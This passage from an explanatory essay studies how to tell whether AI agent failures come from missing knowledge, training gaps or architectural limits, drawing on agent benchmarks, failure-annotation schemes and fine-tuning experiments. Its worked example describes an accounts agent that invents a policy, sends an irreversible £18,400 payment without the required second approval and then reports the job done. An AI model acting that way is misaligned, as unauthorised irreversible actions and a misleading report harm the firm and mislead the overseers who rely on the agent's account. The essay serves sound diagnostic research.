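r also depends on what information the model already had. Chalef and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. Every prompt included one solved game as an example. When all prompts used the same example, which often showed a different kind of chore, the model won 42.8% of games. When the example matched the chore, it won 74.6%. Adding the same skill files raised these win rates to 75.4% and 82.8%, so r was 57% with the fixed example and 32% with the matching one. The matching example already contained part of what the files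 would have supplied. A company that measures r with a bare prompt will credit its files with gains that a decent prompt would also have produced.

### What makes it look too small

An agent may have the information it needs and still fail because there is too much of it. Li and colleagues found that SkillsBench tasks with short or medium-length skill files gained 19.0 and 21.5 points, while tasks with comprehensive documentation gained 0.7. Some of the difference may arise because harder tasks attract longer documentation, but Anthropic's advice to keep instruction files short also suggests that length matters. The Science CUA experiments offer a cleaner comparison because the information came from the same manuals in each case. Putting the manuals directly in the context raised the success rates of four models by 1.5 to 3.4 points. Skill and reference files made from those manuals raised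 them by 5.8 to 7.2 points, and the agents finished sooner. An experimenter who tried only the raw manuals would have underestimated how many failures came from missing knowledge.

Some files are wrong for the situation. The manuals often described a different version of the program from the one the agents were using, and in one attempt with Celestia an agent wasted steps following outdated directions. After the researchers had the files revised based on failed attempts at a separate set of tasks, Grok-4.6's average success rose from 44.70% to 54.59%, which brings r to 27%. The original files had evidently omitted or misstated a lot of important information.

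Wrong or unsuitable guidance also explains many of the tasks that skill files break. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, 73 to 94 tasks in each combination of model and effort went from mostly failing to mostly passing with the files, and 14 to 32 went the other way. In three to nine of the lost tasks, the agent had read the file for that very task. Chalef and colleagues traced one loss in AppWorld to a file that merged two nearly identical versions of a task about a music library. One version concerned songs that the user had liked and downloaded, and the other concerned songs that the user had liked or downloaded, but the file kept only one of the rules. On SkillsBench, 13 of the 87 tasks got worse with the experts' files, typically because a file prescribed an elaborate method when the agent's usual, simpler method worked better.

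The agent must also find the right file. SkillsBench supplies only the files that belong to the task, and Li and colleagues concluded that finding them was usually not the problem. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports tests on 84 of the same tasks under more realistic conditions. In some, the agent had to decide which files to load or search a collection of 34,000. Performance dropped substantially as the conditions became more realistic, even when the experts' files were still available. Kimi, a model from Moonshot AI, loaded files readily without being told to, but didn't get better results.

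Jiang and colleagues mixed each task's correct file with others and increased the pool from 5 files to 100. The agents opened many files that didn't belong to the task, and the share of opened files that were correct fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. Yet their success rate barely changed, from 36.4% to 39.3%. Related files may have helped somewhat, and agents that opened the correct file often failed anyway. In the earlier comparison, agents misapplied or ignored the skill file in 10% of attempts that included one.

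The harness affects these results. On SkillsBench, Claude Opus 4.7 started from nearly the same success rate in Claude Code (43.0%) and OpenHands (42.1%). With identical files, r was 31.9% in Claude Code and 19.1% in OpenHands. A low r may therefore reflect how the harness presents the files more than what the model can do with them.

An agent may also fail because the test is faulty. Before their experiments, the Science CUA team checked all 169 tasks in the benchmark they were using, rewrote 37 and dropped one. Of the 37 rewritten tasks, fifteen had unclear instructions, twelve had errors in the task or the expected answer, and ten had a checking program that rejected valid solutions. If the checker rejects correct work, no information about the job will reliably make the agent pass.

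### Learning new rules from a supplied text

In most of these studies, the agents could do a good part of the work before they received any files. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses tasks that models can't do without the supplied text. Experts wrote 500 texts, such as the legal system of an invented country, the rules of a new game, or a manual for a fictional product, and 1,899 tasks based on them. A text and its task together average about 10,000 tokens, well within what the models accept. The text contains everything required, so the model needs no tools to find information.

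Without the texts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With them, ten leading models of late 2025 solved 17.2% on average. The best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, so its r, the share of failures fixed by supplying the texts, was about 23%. The texts contain all the information the tasks require, so by the simplest reading of the test, more than three-quarters of the failures aren't knowledge gaps.

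The scoring accounts for part of this low figure. According to Epoch AI's *CL-bench* page, a task counts as solved only if the response meets all of its requirements, about 17 on average. In the case that Dou and colleagues describe in detail, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro to launch an urgent drone delivery of hazardous material with a command that would skip the safety checks. The manual contained no such command, and the model correctly refused to use it and offered an alternative. But it left out the manual's mandatory request for airspace clearance and the drone's identification number, so it met two of four requirements and failed the task. The researchers found that GPT-5.1 had ignored something in the text in 55.3% of its failures and misapplied something in 61.5%, and many failures showed both. Results got worse as the texts got longer.

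Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* that GPT-5.1, with a medium reasoning setting, met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. They also tried twelve published methods that search or reorganise the text, or have the model check its own answer. None improved on the plain model by as much as one point, so the model probably did not have trouble finding the relevant passage.

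Only 22.6% of the requirements concerned what the answer should state, while at least 55.4% concerned local rules about how to answer, such as a required format, an order of steps or a special case. For example, a long manual might describe a log of numbered events and prescribe an exact warning label for when a number is missing. A user asks for anything unusual in the log, and the model notices the missing number but leaves out the label. Most of these rules can't be guessed from the user's question, but 95.5% of them can be traced to the supplied text.

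When the researchers told the model to list every rule that an acceptable answer must follow, its lists covered 94.4% of the scored rules, which it had not seen. In the full method, the model writes the list, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the list and repairs it. This raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 22.55% to 28.14%, an r of 7%, and gave similar gains in points for two other models. When the researchers swapped in lists from other tasks, the score fell below the starting point, so the gain came from the rules themselves and not only from the extra computation.

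These failures fit the definition of a training gap fairly well. The model had the information and could extract it when asked, but didn't do so unprompted. A line in an instruction file telling the model to list the rules first might fix some of these failures. But after the full procedure, GPT-5.1 still failed 72% of the tasks, even with a nearly complete list of what each answer needed.

A failure that persists in this test can therefore have several causes. The file may be incomplete or out of date, the agent may not have opened it, or the agent may have read it and ignored a rule. The answer key may also be wrong. The experimenter can rule out some of these by checking the file and the key, shortening the text, placing it in the context and having the model list the rules. If the model still fails, the cause is probably in its weights or architecture, and giving it more information can't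 show which.

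## Reading records of failed work to find the cause

Before researchers can rerun a failed task with the missing information, they have to work out what was missing. The best evidence is usually the agent's trajectory, the full record of its steps, tool calls and observations on one task. Researchers read the trajectories of failed tasks, mark the mistakes and sort them into categories. It is hard to tell from the resulting percentages how many failures come from missing knowledge, because research teams differ in which mistake they count and in what their categories mean.

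### Which mistake annotators count

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTRX*, collected 170 records of failed runs from customer service, cloud maintenance, software development, web research and other work. Annotators read each record twice. They first marked every point where the agent failed to make progress towards a correct result, giving a short description and a reason. Then they looked for the critical failure, the earliest one in the chain of causes from which the agent did not recover, and classified the whole run by that failure's category. Annotation took 20 to 24 minutes per record and 62.5 hours in all.

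Most failed runs contain several mistakes, so it matters which one an annotator blames. Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in 44 failed runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents that handles web and file tasks. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found 381 errors in a sample of 50 failed runs. The agents later repaired 62% of the errors that weren't critical, so an annotator who tags the first mistake will often blame one that the agent fixed, while tagging the last may record only a symptom.

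A run that Qi and colleagues describe shows the difference. An airline customer wanted changes to a reservation for at most $200. At step 13, the agent left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25, it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight to business class, although the policy in its instructions required one cabin class for the whole reservation. The airline's system charged for both flights, several payments failed, and the agent eventually passed the customer to a human colleague. The annotators chose step 25 as the cause of the failure. Correcting the insurance fee would not have fixed the impossible upgrade, and the payments failed only because the agent was attempting that upgrade.

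Qi and colleagues call a step decisive if replacing its action with a correct one would have turned failure into success, assuming everything before it stayed the same and everything after it went well. They define the critical step as the earliest decisive one. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, instead choose the failure whose later effects best explain the outcome, even if an earlier failure exists. A third approach is to tag every type of error that contributed, so the percentages for the error types can add up to more than 100.

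### How far annotators agree

Two people who assign labels at random will sometimes choose the same one, so raw agreement makes labels look more reliable than they are. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Qi and colleagues used a version for three annotators. When their annotators recorded the phase of work in which the critical error occurred, any two agreed on 84.0% of the customer-service runs. About 61% of the errors fell into a single phase, so annotators labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 41% of runs. This makes κ about (0.84 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or 0.73.

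Barke and colleagues had three annotators label the same 30 trajectories and report a mean pairwise κ of 0.89. In the results of Qi and colleagues, agreement depends much more on what the annotators had to decide. On customer-service runs, κ was 0.91 for the critical step, 0.73 for the phase of work and 0.41 for what the error conflicted with, such as the task instructions or an earlier observation. On long programming runs, the values were 0.67, 0.42 and 0.38. People evidently agree more easily on where a run went wrong than on what kind of mistake it was.

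Even these figures may be too favourable. The annotators saw suggestions from three language models before deciding, which could have pulled them towards the same answer. The researchers also dropped 24 of the 110 programming runs because no two annotators picked the same step.

Language models do much worse at finding the critical step alone. Qi and colleagues' system, which breaks the job into stages, found the exact step in 34.1% of runs on average over seven sets of trajectories. The best model working from a single prompt found it in 31.3%. Jiang and colleagues' finding that skill files mostly supply procedures relies on a language model's classifications, so it should be treated with some caution. Their model had an easier job, though, since it could compare three attempts at the same task.

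### One failed payment under two taxonomies

Suppose a manager asks the accounts agent to pay an invoice from a printing firm called Larkfield. The trajectory shows five steps:

1. The agent searches the ledger under a misspelt name, finds nothing, corrects the spelling and finds an invoice for £18,400.
2. It opens the invoice, which carries one manager's approval.
3. It writes that one approval is enough under company policy, although it has opened no document about company policy.
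4. It sends the payment, which the bank cannot recall.
5. It reports that the job is done.

The finance director objects, because the firm requires two approvals above £10,000. Nobody had told the agent.

Under the definition that Barke and colleagues use, the critical failure is step 3, because the agent repaired its spelling mistake, and the payment and the report followed from what it wrote about policy. Of their nine categories, the best fit is probably "invention of new information", because the agent stated a rule that none of its inputs contained. Another category, "under-specified user intent", covers runs in which the agent could not complete the task because it lacked information. But this agent didn't get stuck, and each critical failure can have only one label.

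Bi and colleagues use ten categories, four of which concern reasoning. "Insufficient context" means that the model's input lacked essential information. "Wrong context" means that the model used irrelevant or misleading information. "Context miss" means that it overlooked something relevant in the history, and "instruction unfollowing" means that it did not follow its instructions. The Larkfield payment is a clear case of insufficient context.

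Both labels describe step 3 accurately, but they could lead to different remedies. A developer who reads "invention" might try to train the model to make fewer things up, while one who reads "insufficient context" would add the approval rule to a file. Either might work. A careful new clerk who didn't know the rule would have asked before sending £18,400, so the failure reflects a gap in training as well as in knowledge.

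If the rule had been in the agent's instructions, the two schemes would roughly agree that the agent failed to follow instructions. If it had been in a shared folder that the agent could search but never opened, Bi and colleagues would still label the failure "insufficient context", because the rule never reached the model's input. That label therefore covers both rules the agent had no way of finding and rules it didn't look for.

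The choice of list can also influence the result before anyone reads a trajectory. In *AgentAtlas*, Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) had eight models diagnose invented cases, sometimes with a list of permitted labels and sometimes in their own words. Removing the list could substantially change the models' agreement with the intended labels. The paper's nine failure categories are supposedly those of Barke and colleagues with minor wording changes, but none covers missing information. The Larkfield payment would probably count as a constraint violation under this list.

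### How often the labels point to missing information

Barke and colleagues' results cover four groups of failed runs. The customer-service agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and failed 39 of 115 retail tasks. The cloud agents diagnosed recurring faults in online services. The last column combines runs from two earlier collections, mostly by teams of agents. Each figure is the percentage of runs in a group whose critical failure had that label.

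| Critical failure | Customer service (39 runs) | Cloud faults (42) | Web and files (44) | Earlier collections (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-specified user intent: information incomplete at that point | 33.3 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misinterpretation of tool output | 20.5 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 33.3 |
| Failure to follow instructions or the plan | 20.5 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 33.3 |
| Invention of new information | 2.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
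| Intent–plan misalignment: goal misunderstood | 15.4 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Guardrails triggered: blocked by safety rules or access limits | 0 | 0 | 20.5 | 2.2 |
| System failure, such as an unreachable service | 2.6 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Intent not supported: no tool for the request | 5.1 | 0 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Invalid tool call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

Incomplete information was the critical failure in 21 of the 170 runs (12%), 13 in customer service and 8 in cloud. That percentage depends on how many runs the researchers took from each source. It is also a poor estimate of what learning on the job could fix. The customer-service agent already had the shop's policy, so in most cases the missing information was probably about the customer's request. An employee gets that by asking the customer, and remembering earlier customers would seldom help.

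Other rows may also include failures caused by missing knowledge. For example, if an agent misreads a status code in a ledger because nobody has explained the firm's codes, the failure would count as misinterpretation of tool output, which is the largest or joint largest category in three of the four groups. The share of failures that a colleague's explanation could have prevented could therefore be higher or lower than 12%.

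Qi and colleagues annotated 400 failed customer-service runs by DeepSeek-Reasoner, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max, and classified the critical errors by phase of work. Among the critical errors whose phase at least two annotators agreed on, 60.7% were in reasoning, 14.8% in planning, 13.5% in observation, 6.1% in action and 4.8% in verification. In an observation error, the agent misread or ignored what a tool had returned, so it already had the information. Most reasoning errors are wrong conclusions drawn from what is already in the record. But in one subtype, which made up 14.5% of the critical errors, the agent relies on something that isn't in the record, as the accounts agent did with its imagined policy.

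This scheme has no category for information that the agent never received. An error counts only if it conflicts with something an annotator can point to, such as the instructions, an earlier observation or the agent's own words. In the smaller sample of 50 runs, the annotators also had instructions not to fill in unstated steps from their own knowledge of the task. This restriction makes annotation less subjective, but it prevents an annotator from writing that the agent should have known about the second approval. Conflicts with the task or the history account for 98.7% of the classified errors in customer service, but this doesn't mean that agents lacked information in only 1.3% of cases, because the method would have found very few such cases even if they were common.

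Knowledge gaps are easy to overlook in the figures on agents that operate ordinary software, because they can be counted as reasoning errors. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,019 runs on web, desktop and mobile systems, of which 579 failed. Annotators tagged each failed run with one or more types of error, and 86% of these runs were tagged with reasoning and planning errors. That category includes missing knowledge of the software, along with faulty logic, a badly divided task, stopping too early and repeating the same action. The published figure doesn't separate them, so the 86% could include many knowledge gaps or very few.

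The agent in the Science CUA experiments that didn't know the right KAlgebra function would fall into this category. KAlgebra is one of the programs Sun and colleagues installed on their machines. Their annotators agreed quite well on the first reading (unanimously on 75% of runs), but this measures agreement on whether a task succeeded, so it is weak evidence about the error types.

In some failures, the agent could have found the information it needed. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on updating software documentation after a change to the code or a report of a gap. In 33.1% of the 1,267 edits audited, both good and bad, the agent had missed decisive evidence and made a plausible assumption instead. The benchmark excluded tasks that needed information from outside the supplied files, so the evidence was in those files. A new technical writer might make the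 same mistake once and then learn where to look. An agent could store that lesson as a procedure, though written procedures did little to improve checking in Jiang and colleagues' tests.

### Information that the agent has to ask for

In an office, a colleague often has the missing information. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, tested what happens when the same facts become harder to reach. They gave four OpenAI models, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, three attempts at each of 18 customer-service tasks.

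In the simplest setting, the agent had all the shop's tools and only had to talk to the customer. In another, it had no tools and sent its requests to a single participant who had them all. In the hardest, the tools and knowledge were divided among six participants, none of whom announced what they could do or referred the agent to anyone else. Language models played the customer and the participants. The average success rates were 83%, 74% and 45%, or 36, 56 and 118 failures out of 216 attempts in each setting.

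A program then compared the log of each failed attempt with a known solution and sorted the failures by how far each attempt had got. The table below gives the labels for the 118 failures in the hardest setting. The counts in the third and fifth rows were worked out from the totals.

| Label | Meaning | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested | A required fact was missing, and the agent approached nobody who held one | 12 |
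| Requested but not obtained | The agent approached a holder but still lacked a required fact | 72 |
| Obtained but not delivered | The agent had every required fact but attempted no action | 10 |
| Delivered but incorrect | The agent acted, but its actions were wrong or incomplete | 19 |
| Correct but unconfirmed | The agent took the right actions, but the task still failed | 5 |

In 84 of the 118 failures (71%), the agent lacked a required fact and attempted no action. In all but 12 of those 84, it had approached someone who could have supplied the fact. An instruction to ask before giving up might be enough to fix the 12 cases where it hadn't, but asking and not getting the answer is a different problem.

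Taxonomies for teams of agents can hide this difference. MAST, by Cemri and colleagues, sorts failures by whether they arise from the team's design, coordination or verification. The Who&When collection records which agent was responsible for a failure and at which step. According to Hsu and Lu, MAST's label for stopping too early covers the first three rows of the table, so it would group 94 of the 118 failures under one label.

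Even the finer labels don't show who was at fault. The 72 agents that asked questions without success may have asked unclear ones, or the simulated colleagues may have answered poorly. Hsu and Lu say that their data cannot separate these two causes, and that the labels describe where an attempt stopped, not why.

The gap between the models suggests that some of the difficulty lay with the agents. In the hardest setting, GPT-5.2 ended 37 of its 54 attempts without a required fact and without acting, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 10 of 54. The newer model started with no more knowledge of this invented shop, so its advantage came from general skill at getting what it needed, and the older model's extra failures look like training gaps.

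There are signs of a knowledge gap too. The agents sent 5.4 to 7.3 questions per attempt to participants who couldn't answer them, compared with 1.3 to 1.9 when there was only one participant to ask. An employee who had worked with the six colleagues for a week would know who handled refunds and who handled addresses. Toner's colleague at Georgetown has this kind of knowledge about the university's finance staff, and an agent could keep at least some of it in a file. Hsu and Lu suggest adding a setting in which the agent receives a list of who can do what. If most of the 72 failures then disappeared, the cause would have been that the agents lacked this information. If the failures remained, the cause would be something else about the agents or the simulated colleagues.

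Across the three settings, the share of failures from missing information also depended on the test. When the agent had direct access to everything, 23 of its 36 failures were incorrect deliveries. When six people held the same facts, the most common failure was not obtaining them. Most agent benchmarks resemble the first arrangement, while many jobs resemble the second, so benchmark trajectories probably understate how often an agent at work would lack something it needed.

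### From a label to a cause

Qi and colleagues find the critical step by imagining that the agent had acted correctly there. Finding a knowledge gap instead requires imagining that the agent had different information. At step 3 of the Larkfield payment, a correct action would have been to ask for a second approval. The agent might have done so if someone had told it the rule, if its instructions had said to look up the policy before paying anyone, or if its training had made it more cautious about large sums. Step 3 gets the same label in all three cases. Annotators also judge whether a correct action would have saved the run by reading the record, without testing that action.

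An experimenter can learn more by having someone who knows the job write down the one sentence that should have changed the agent's decision, here the rule about two approvals. She then checks whether the sentence was already in the agent's context, in a file it could have opened, or in neither place. Next she restores the ledger and the record to the moment before the critical step and lets the agent continue several times under different conditions:

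- **With nothing added.** If it often succeeds, the original failure was partly bad luck.
- **With a general reminder to check the policy.** If this is enough, the agent could have found the rule and lacked the habit of looking.
- **With the rule itself.** If only this works, the failure was a knowledge gap.

If the agent fails under all three conditions, the record at least shows the step at which to test for a weakness in the weights or the architecture.

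Qi and colleagues had their system diagnose failed attempts by the model GLM-5.1 at customer-service and programming tasks, put each diagnosis in the model's instructions and ran the same task again. Average success rose from 78.1% to 88.9%, so the diagnoses seem to have fixed about half of the failures. Some of the gain may be luck, because only failed tasks got another attempt and the comparison doesn't include a second attempt without a diagnosis. Simply asking a model to find the critical error and write feedback raised success almost as much, to 87.3%.

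Their second experiment is closer to learning on the job. The researchers gave the agent all the diagnoses from a third of the tasks while it worked on the other two thirds. Average success rose by 5.7 points, which eliminated about a quarter of the failures. On the programming tasks, the gain was three more successes out of 67. The simpler diagnoses were less reliable in this experiment, and they lowered the success rate on airline tasks by three points. A wrong diagnosis of an earlier failure can evidently do harm when an agent applies it to a later task.

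A simulated shop is easy to reset to the moment before the mistake, but a real office often can't be. Here, the £18,400 has already left the account. The finance director can still add the rule to the agent's file and watch the next few invoices above £10,000. If the agent asks for a second approval each time, she has good evidence that it lacked the rule, though she won't know whether a reminder to check the policy would have been enough.

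## Fine-tuning a model to see whether the weakness can be trained away

Suppose the accounts agent still pays one large invoice in ten on a single approval, even though its context now includes the rule requiring two. The experimenter has already supplied the information, so she has to look for the cause in the weights or the architecture. If she can train the model, she fine-tunes it on several hundred invoices labeled with the correct handling, then tests it on other invoices.

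### What the result can prove

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on examples of a particular task. Each example pairs an input x, such as an invoice together with the firm's policy, with the correct output y. The training program computes how improbable the correct output is under the current weights:

L(θ) = −[log π_θ(y₁ | x) + log π_θ(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the correct output. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this over all the examples without changing the architecture.

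If the new weights θ′ handle unfamiliar invoices correctly, then some setting of the weights can do the task, so the architecture was not the obstacle. One success is enough to establish this, but a failed attempt proves much less, since another training run might succeed. If a few hours of training removes a weakness, an agent could also lose it through experience on the job, provided its operator was willing to update the weights.

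However, fine-tuning can't show whether a weakness is a training gap or a knowledge gap, because training on enough invoices would also teach the two-approval rule to a model that had never encountered it. This is a good reason to supply the information first and train afterwards.

A fair test needs inputs that weren't in the training set, because a model with billions of weights can memorise several thousand answers. Some of the test inputs should also be longer than any in training, since a model trained on invoices of up to ten lines may learn a method that works for ten lines and fails at forty. Success on these longer inputs, called length generalisation, is strong evidence that the model has learned a general method.

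The model also needs enough training data, in a form it can learn from. Nacar, Alquffari and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action in Arabic*, trained a small model to turn Arabic requests into tool calls. At first, each example began with descriptions of every available tool, often more than 4,900 tokens long. The training program cut each example off at 2,048 tokens, which removed the correct tool call at the end. An experimenter who stopped there might have blamed the model for failing to learn. The researchers instead listed only five tools per example, which shortened the median prompt to about 793 tokens.

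Lenient scoring can mislead in the other direction. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (Santillana, 2026) compared two small Spanish-language models for computer security, with about 660 million and 1.1 billion weights. Their scores for using tools were almost identical, 0.660 and 0.650, but the scoring program could give credit to any reply that named the right tool. When Santillana checked for tool calls that a program could execute, the smaller model had written them on all six examples and the larger one on none.

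### Finding the first and the last occurrence

A model working on a document constantly looks things up in its context and copies parts of it. In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning to find out which failures at these two operations come from training and which come from the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models.

In their retrieval tasks, the model receives a string of letters and digits, a separator and a query token. It must output the token immediately to the left or right of the query token in the string. The query token may appear once, or several times, in which case the task specifies the first or the last occurrence. Here is a short example:

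m 4 k 7 p k 2 9 # k

The query is k, which appears in the third and sixth positions. The first k has 4 to its left and 7 to its right, and the last k has p to its left and 2 to its right.

A transformer can find the first k by a method that works at any length. Attention takes in only earlier text, so each position can record whether its token has appeared before. The k in the third position has no earlier match, so it gets a mark meaning "first". The k in the sixth position has one, so it gets no mark. Later tokens can't change these marks. In the next layer, the position holding 7 records that it follows a first k. The query then attends to the position with that record and copies its token. Each step is a yes-or-no match, so a longer string doesn't make any step harder.

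No position can carry a mark meaning "last" in the same way, because whether the k in the sixth position is the last one depends on tokens that come after it. The model has to make the choice at the query, where both occurrences match and it must prefer the nearer. One simple way is for attention to score each earlier position by whether it matches and how far back it is:

score = B × match − λ × distance

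Here match is 1 for a k and 0 for anything else. With B = 100 and λ = 1, the first k is seven tokens back and scores 93, the last k is four tokens back and scores 96, and the separator scores −1, so the last k scores highest. If we insert 146 other tokens, none of them k, just before the separator, the last k is 150 tokens back and scores −50. The separator still scores −1, so attention goes to the wrong place. A larger B would fix this case but fail on a longer one. Training on strings of up to 100 tokens doesn't push B higher than those strings require.

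This scoring rule is a simplified illustration. Veitsman and colleagues' proof uses C-RASP[pos], a small programming language whose instructions mirror what a transformer's layers can compute and which restricts how programs use positions. Huang and colleagues had shown, under a formal model of training, that if a task has a C-RASP[pos] program, a transformer that learns the task on short inputs will also succeed on longer ones. The evidence for the reverse comes from experiments, in which models generally failed on longer inputs when the task had no such program.

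Veitsman and colleagues proved that a program exists for the first occurrence but not for the last. A program also exists for copying a string if every token in it is different, but not if tokens repeat. Direction doesn't affect whether a program exists, so the theory implies that left and right are equally hard, as are copying forwards and backwards.

### What the models did before and after fine-tuning

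The researchers first tested the tasks by prompting alone. They gave worked examples to two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion weights) and two of Qwen2.5 (7 and 32 billion), and ran 1,500 strings at each length from 10 to 50 tokens for each of three random seeds. The table compares these results with the theory and with the fine-tuning experiment.

| Task | C-RASP[pos] program? | Llama and Qwen, prompted, up to 50 tokens | GPT-2, fine-tuned on up to 100 tokens, tested on 101–200 |
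|---|---|---|---|
| Right neighbour, query appears once | Yes | Fairly good | Perfect |
| Left neighbour, query appears once | Yes | Worse than right | Perfect |
| Neighbour of first occurrence | Yes | Poor, left worse than right | Perfect |
| Neighbour of last occurrence | No | Poor, left worse than right | Accuracy falls |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | Yes | Good forwards, worse backwards | Perfect |
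| Copying, repeated tokens | No | Near perfect forwards, worse backwards | Accuracy falls |

Prompting was a poor way to judge the architecture. Every model did better to the right than to the left, whatever the prompt or length, although in theory the two directions are equally hard. The models also did badly at finding the first occurrence, which a transformer can learn to do in a general way. They were almost perfect at copying short strings with repeated tokens, which a transformer can't learn to do in a general way. An experimenter who relied on prompts would have blamed the architecture for a gap in training and missed a limit that appears only in longer text.

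The researchers found that limit by asking the models to copy meaningless Latin-like paragraphs of about 500 tokens. Errors almost always began at a token that was followed by different tokens elsewhere in the paragraph, so matching it to an earlier occurrence wasn't enough to determine what came next. The models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly, probably because the meaning helped them choose the next word. Strings of identifiers don't have that kind of meaning, and mistakes in them are hard to spot.

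The researchers fine-tuned the version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, an older model than those they had prompted. They trained it separately on each task, with inputs of up to 100 tokens, and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200. GPT-2 has a separate learned vector for each position in the text, so they shifted each training example to a random starting position. Otherwise, the vectors for positions above 100 would have received no training on these tasks. In the long retrieval tests, they put every occurrence of the query token in the first half of the string, so that the model had to look far back. They counted only training runs in which the loss had fallen to zero, so unfinished training can't explain poor results on long inputs.

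Accuracy on the longer inputs stayed perfect for every task with a program and fell for every task without one. The difference between left and right largely disappeared, so the weakness on the left was a training gap that the same architecture could overcome with practice. The trouble with last occurrences and repeated tokens remained after fine-tuning.

Veitsman and colleagues traced the left–right difference to certain attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention step. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, while anti-induction heads copy what came before it. Removing the induction heads ruined forward copying but barely affected backward copying, and removing the anti-induction heads did the reverse. The researchers think ordinary text gives a model far more practice at continuing a repeated phrase than at reciting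 it backwards. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads.

The researchers fine-tuned only one model, and Huang and colleagues' proof covers only models that encode positions as GPT-2 does. Llama and Qwen encode them differently, and the evidence for those models is experimental. The remaining failures are also failures to generalise from short strings to longer ones. GPT-2 learned to find the last occurrence in strings of up to 100 tokens, so the architecture can do the task at that length. Training on strings of 200 might well have fixed the failures between 101 and 200, and a large model trained on very long texts may rarely be given a string long enough to make it fail. The researchers leave open whether the limit matters for such models. Under the definitions used here, it is an architectural gap only if the model has to handle inputs of any length.

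A programming agent could run into both problems in ordinary work. The researchers gave Llama 3 models a list of commits, the saved changes in a software project, each with a long identifier of letters and digits. When the models had to list the commits to undo, they did so almost perfectly, because the order was the same as in the record. They did worse at listing commits in reverse, as a programmer does when applying them to another version of the software. Fine-tuning could remove the weakness at reversing. For exact copying, Veitsman and colleagues suggest working around the problem with a tool that copies and pastes the text.

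### When the training recipe is at fault

A failed fine-tune may mean only that the experimenter chose the wrong way to train. The clearest example is multiplication, which large language models have often got wrong when they had to give the answer directly. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. After standard fine-tuning on questions and answers, it got less than 1% right. A twelve-layer model did no better, so an experimenter might well have concluded that transformers can't multiply.

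The difficulty lies in the middle digits. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, so that in 12 × 34 we have a₀ = 2, a₁ = 1, b₀ = 4 and b₁ = 3. Digit k of the answer comes from

ĉ_k = (sum of all products aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from digit k − 1

The digit is the remainder after dividing ĉ_k by 10, and the carry is the quotient. For 12 × 34, ĉ₀ = 2 × 4 = 8, which gives the digit 8. Then ĉ₁ = 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives the digit 0 and a carry of 1. Adding that carry gives ĉ₂ = 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408. With four-digit factors, the digit at k = 3 depends on ten of the sixteen products, four directly and six through the carry.

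During standard training, the model quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one. It learned the third digit from the right more slowly and never learned the remaining four. Bai and colleagues confirmed this by changing single digits of the factors and measuring the effect on each digit of the answer. In the failing model, many of the links between factor digits and answer digits that a correct method requires were missing. Training had reached a partial solution that no small change to the weights could improve.

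Two training methods solved the problem without changing the architecture. One, implicit chain of thought, started with examples that included the written working, such as 48 + 360 for 12 × 34. Each pass through the data then removed a few more tokens from the beginning of the working, until only the question and answer remained. The same two-layer model reached 100% accuracy. Its first layer computed products of digit pairs and stored them at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected the products needed for each digit of the answer. The other method used no written working but added a second training target, the running sum ĉ_k, and the model again reached 100% accuracy.

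The failure at four-digit multiplication was therefore a training gap, but closing it required someone to know the intermediate steps and build them into the training. An agent that learned only from corrections to its final answers might keep failing, as the standard model did, because the corrections would contain the same information as the original examples.

Success at one length may not carry over to longer numbers. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency*, notes that careful training choices raised another transformer's accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0% to 99.9%, but only at that fixed length. According to Wei, changing how the model handles positions or writes out its steps has extended success to two or three times the training length. He argues that the difficulty comes from laying the digits out in a line and processing them with a transformer, not from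 multiplication itself. He arranged the products of all pairs of binary digits in a grid and trained a small network to repeatedly update each cell from its immediate neighbours. The 321-weight network trained on numbers of two to six binary digits and multiplied every test pair correctly at all lengths tried, up to 4,096 binary digits. A transformer trained on the same grid learned the single update perfectly but failed when it had to repeat it on larger grids.

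Wei's comparison supports the view that length generalization depends on architecture, though his grid already contains all the digit products, so part of the multiplication is done in advance. His network also performs more steps for longer numbers, which a transformer answering in one forward pass can't do. The question has little practical importance for an agent with a calculator.

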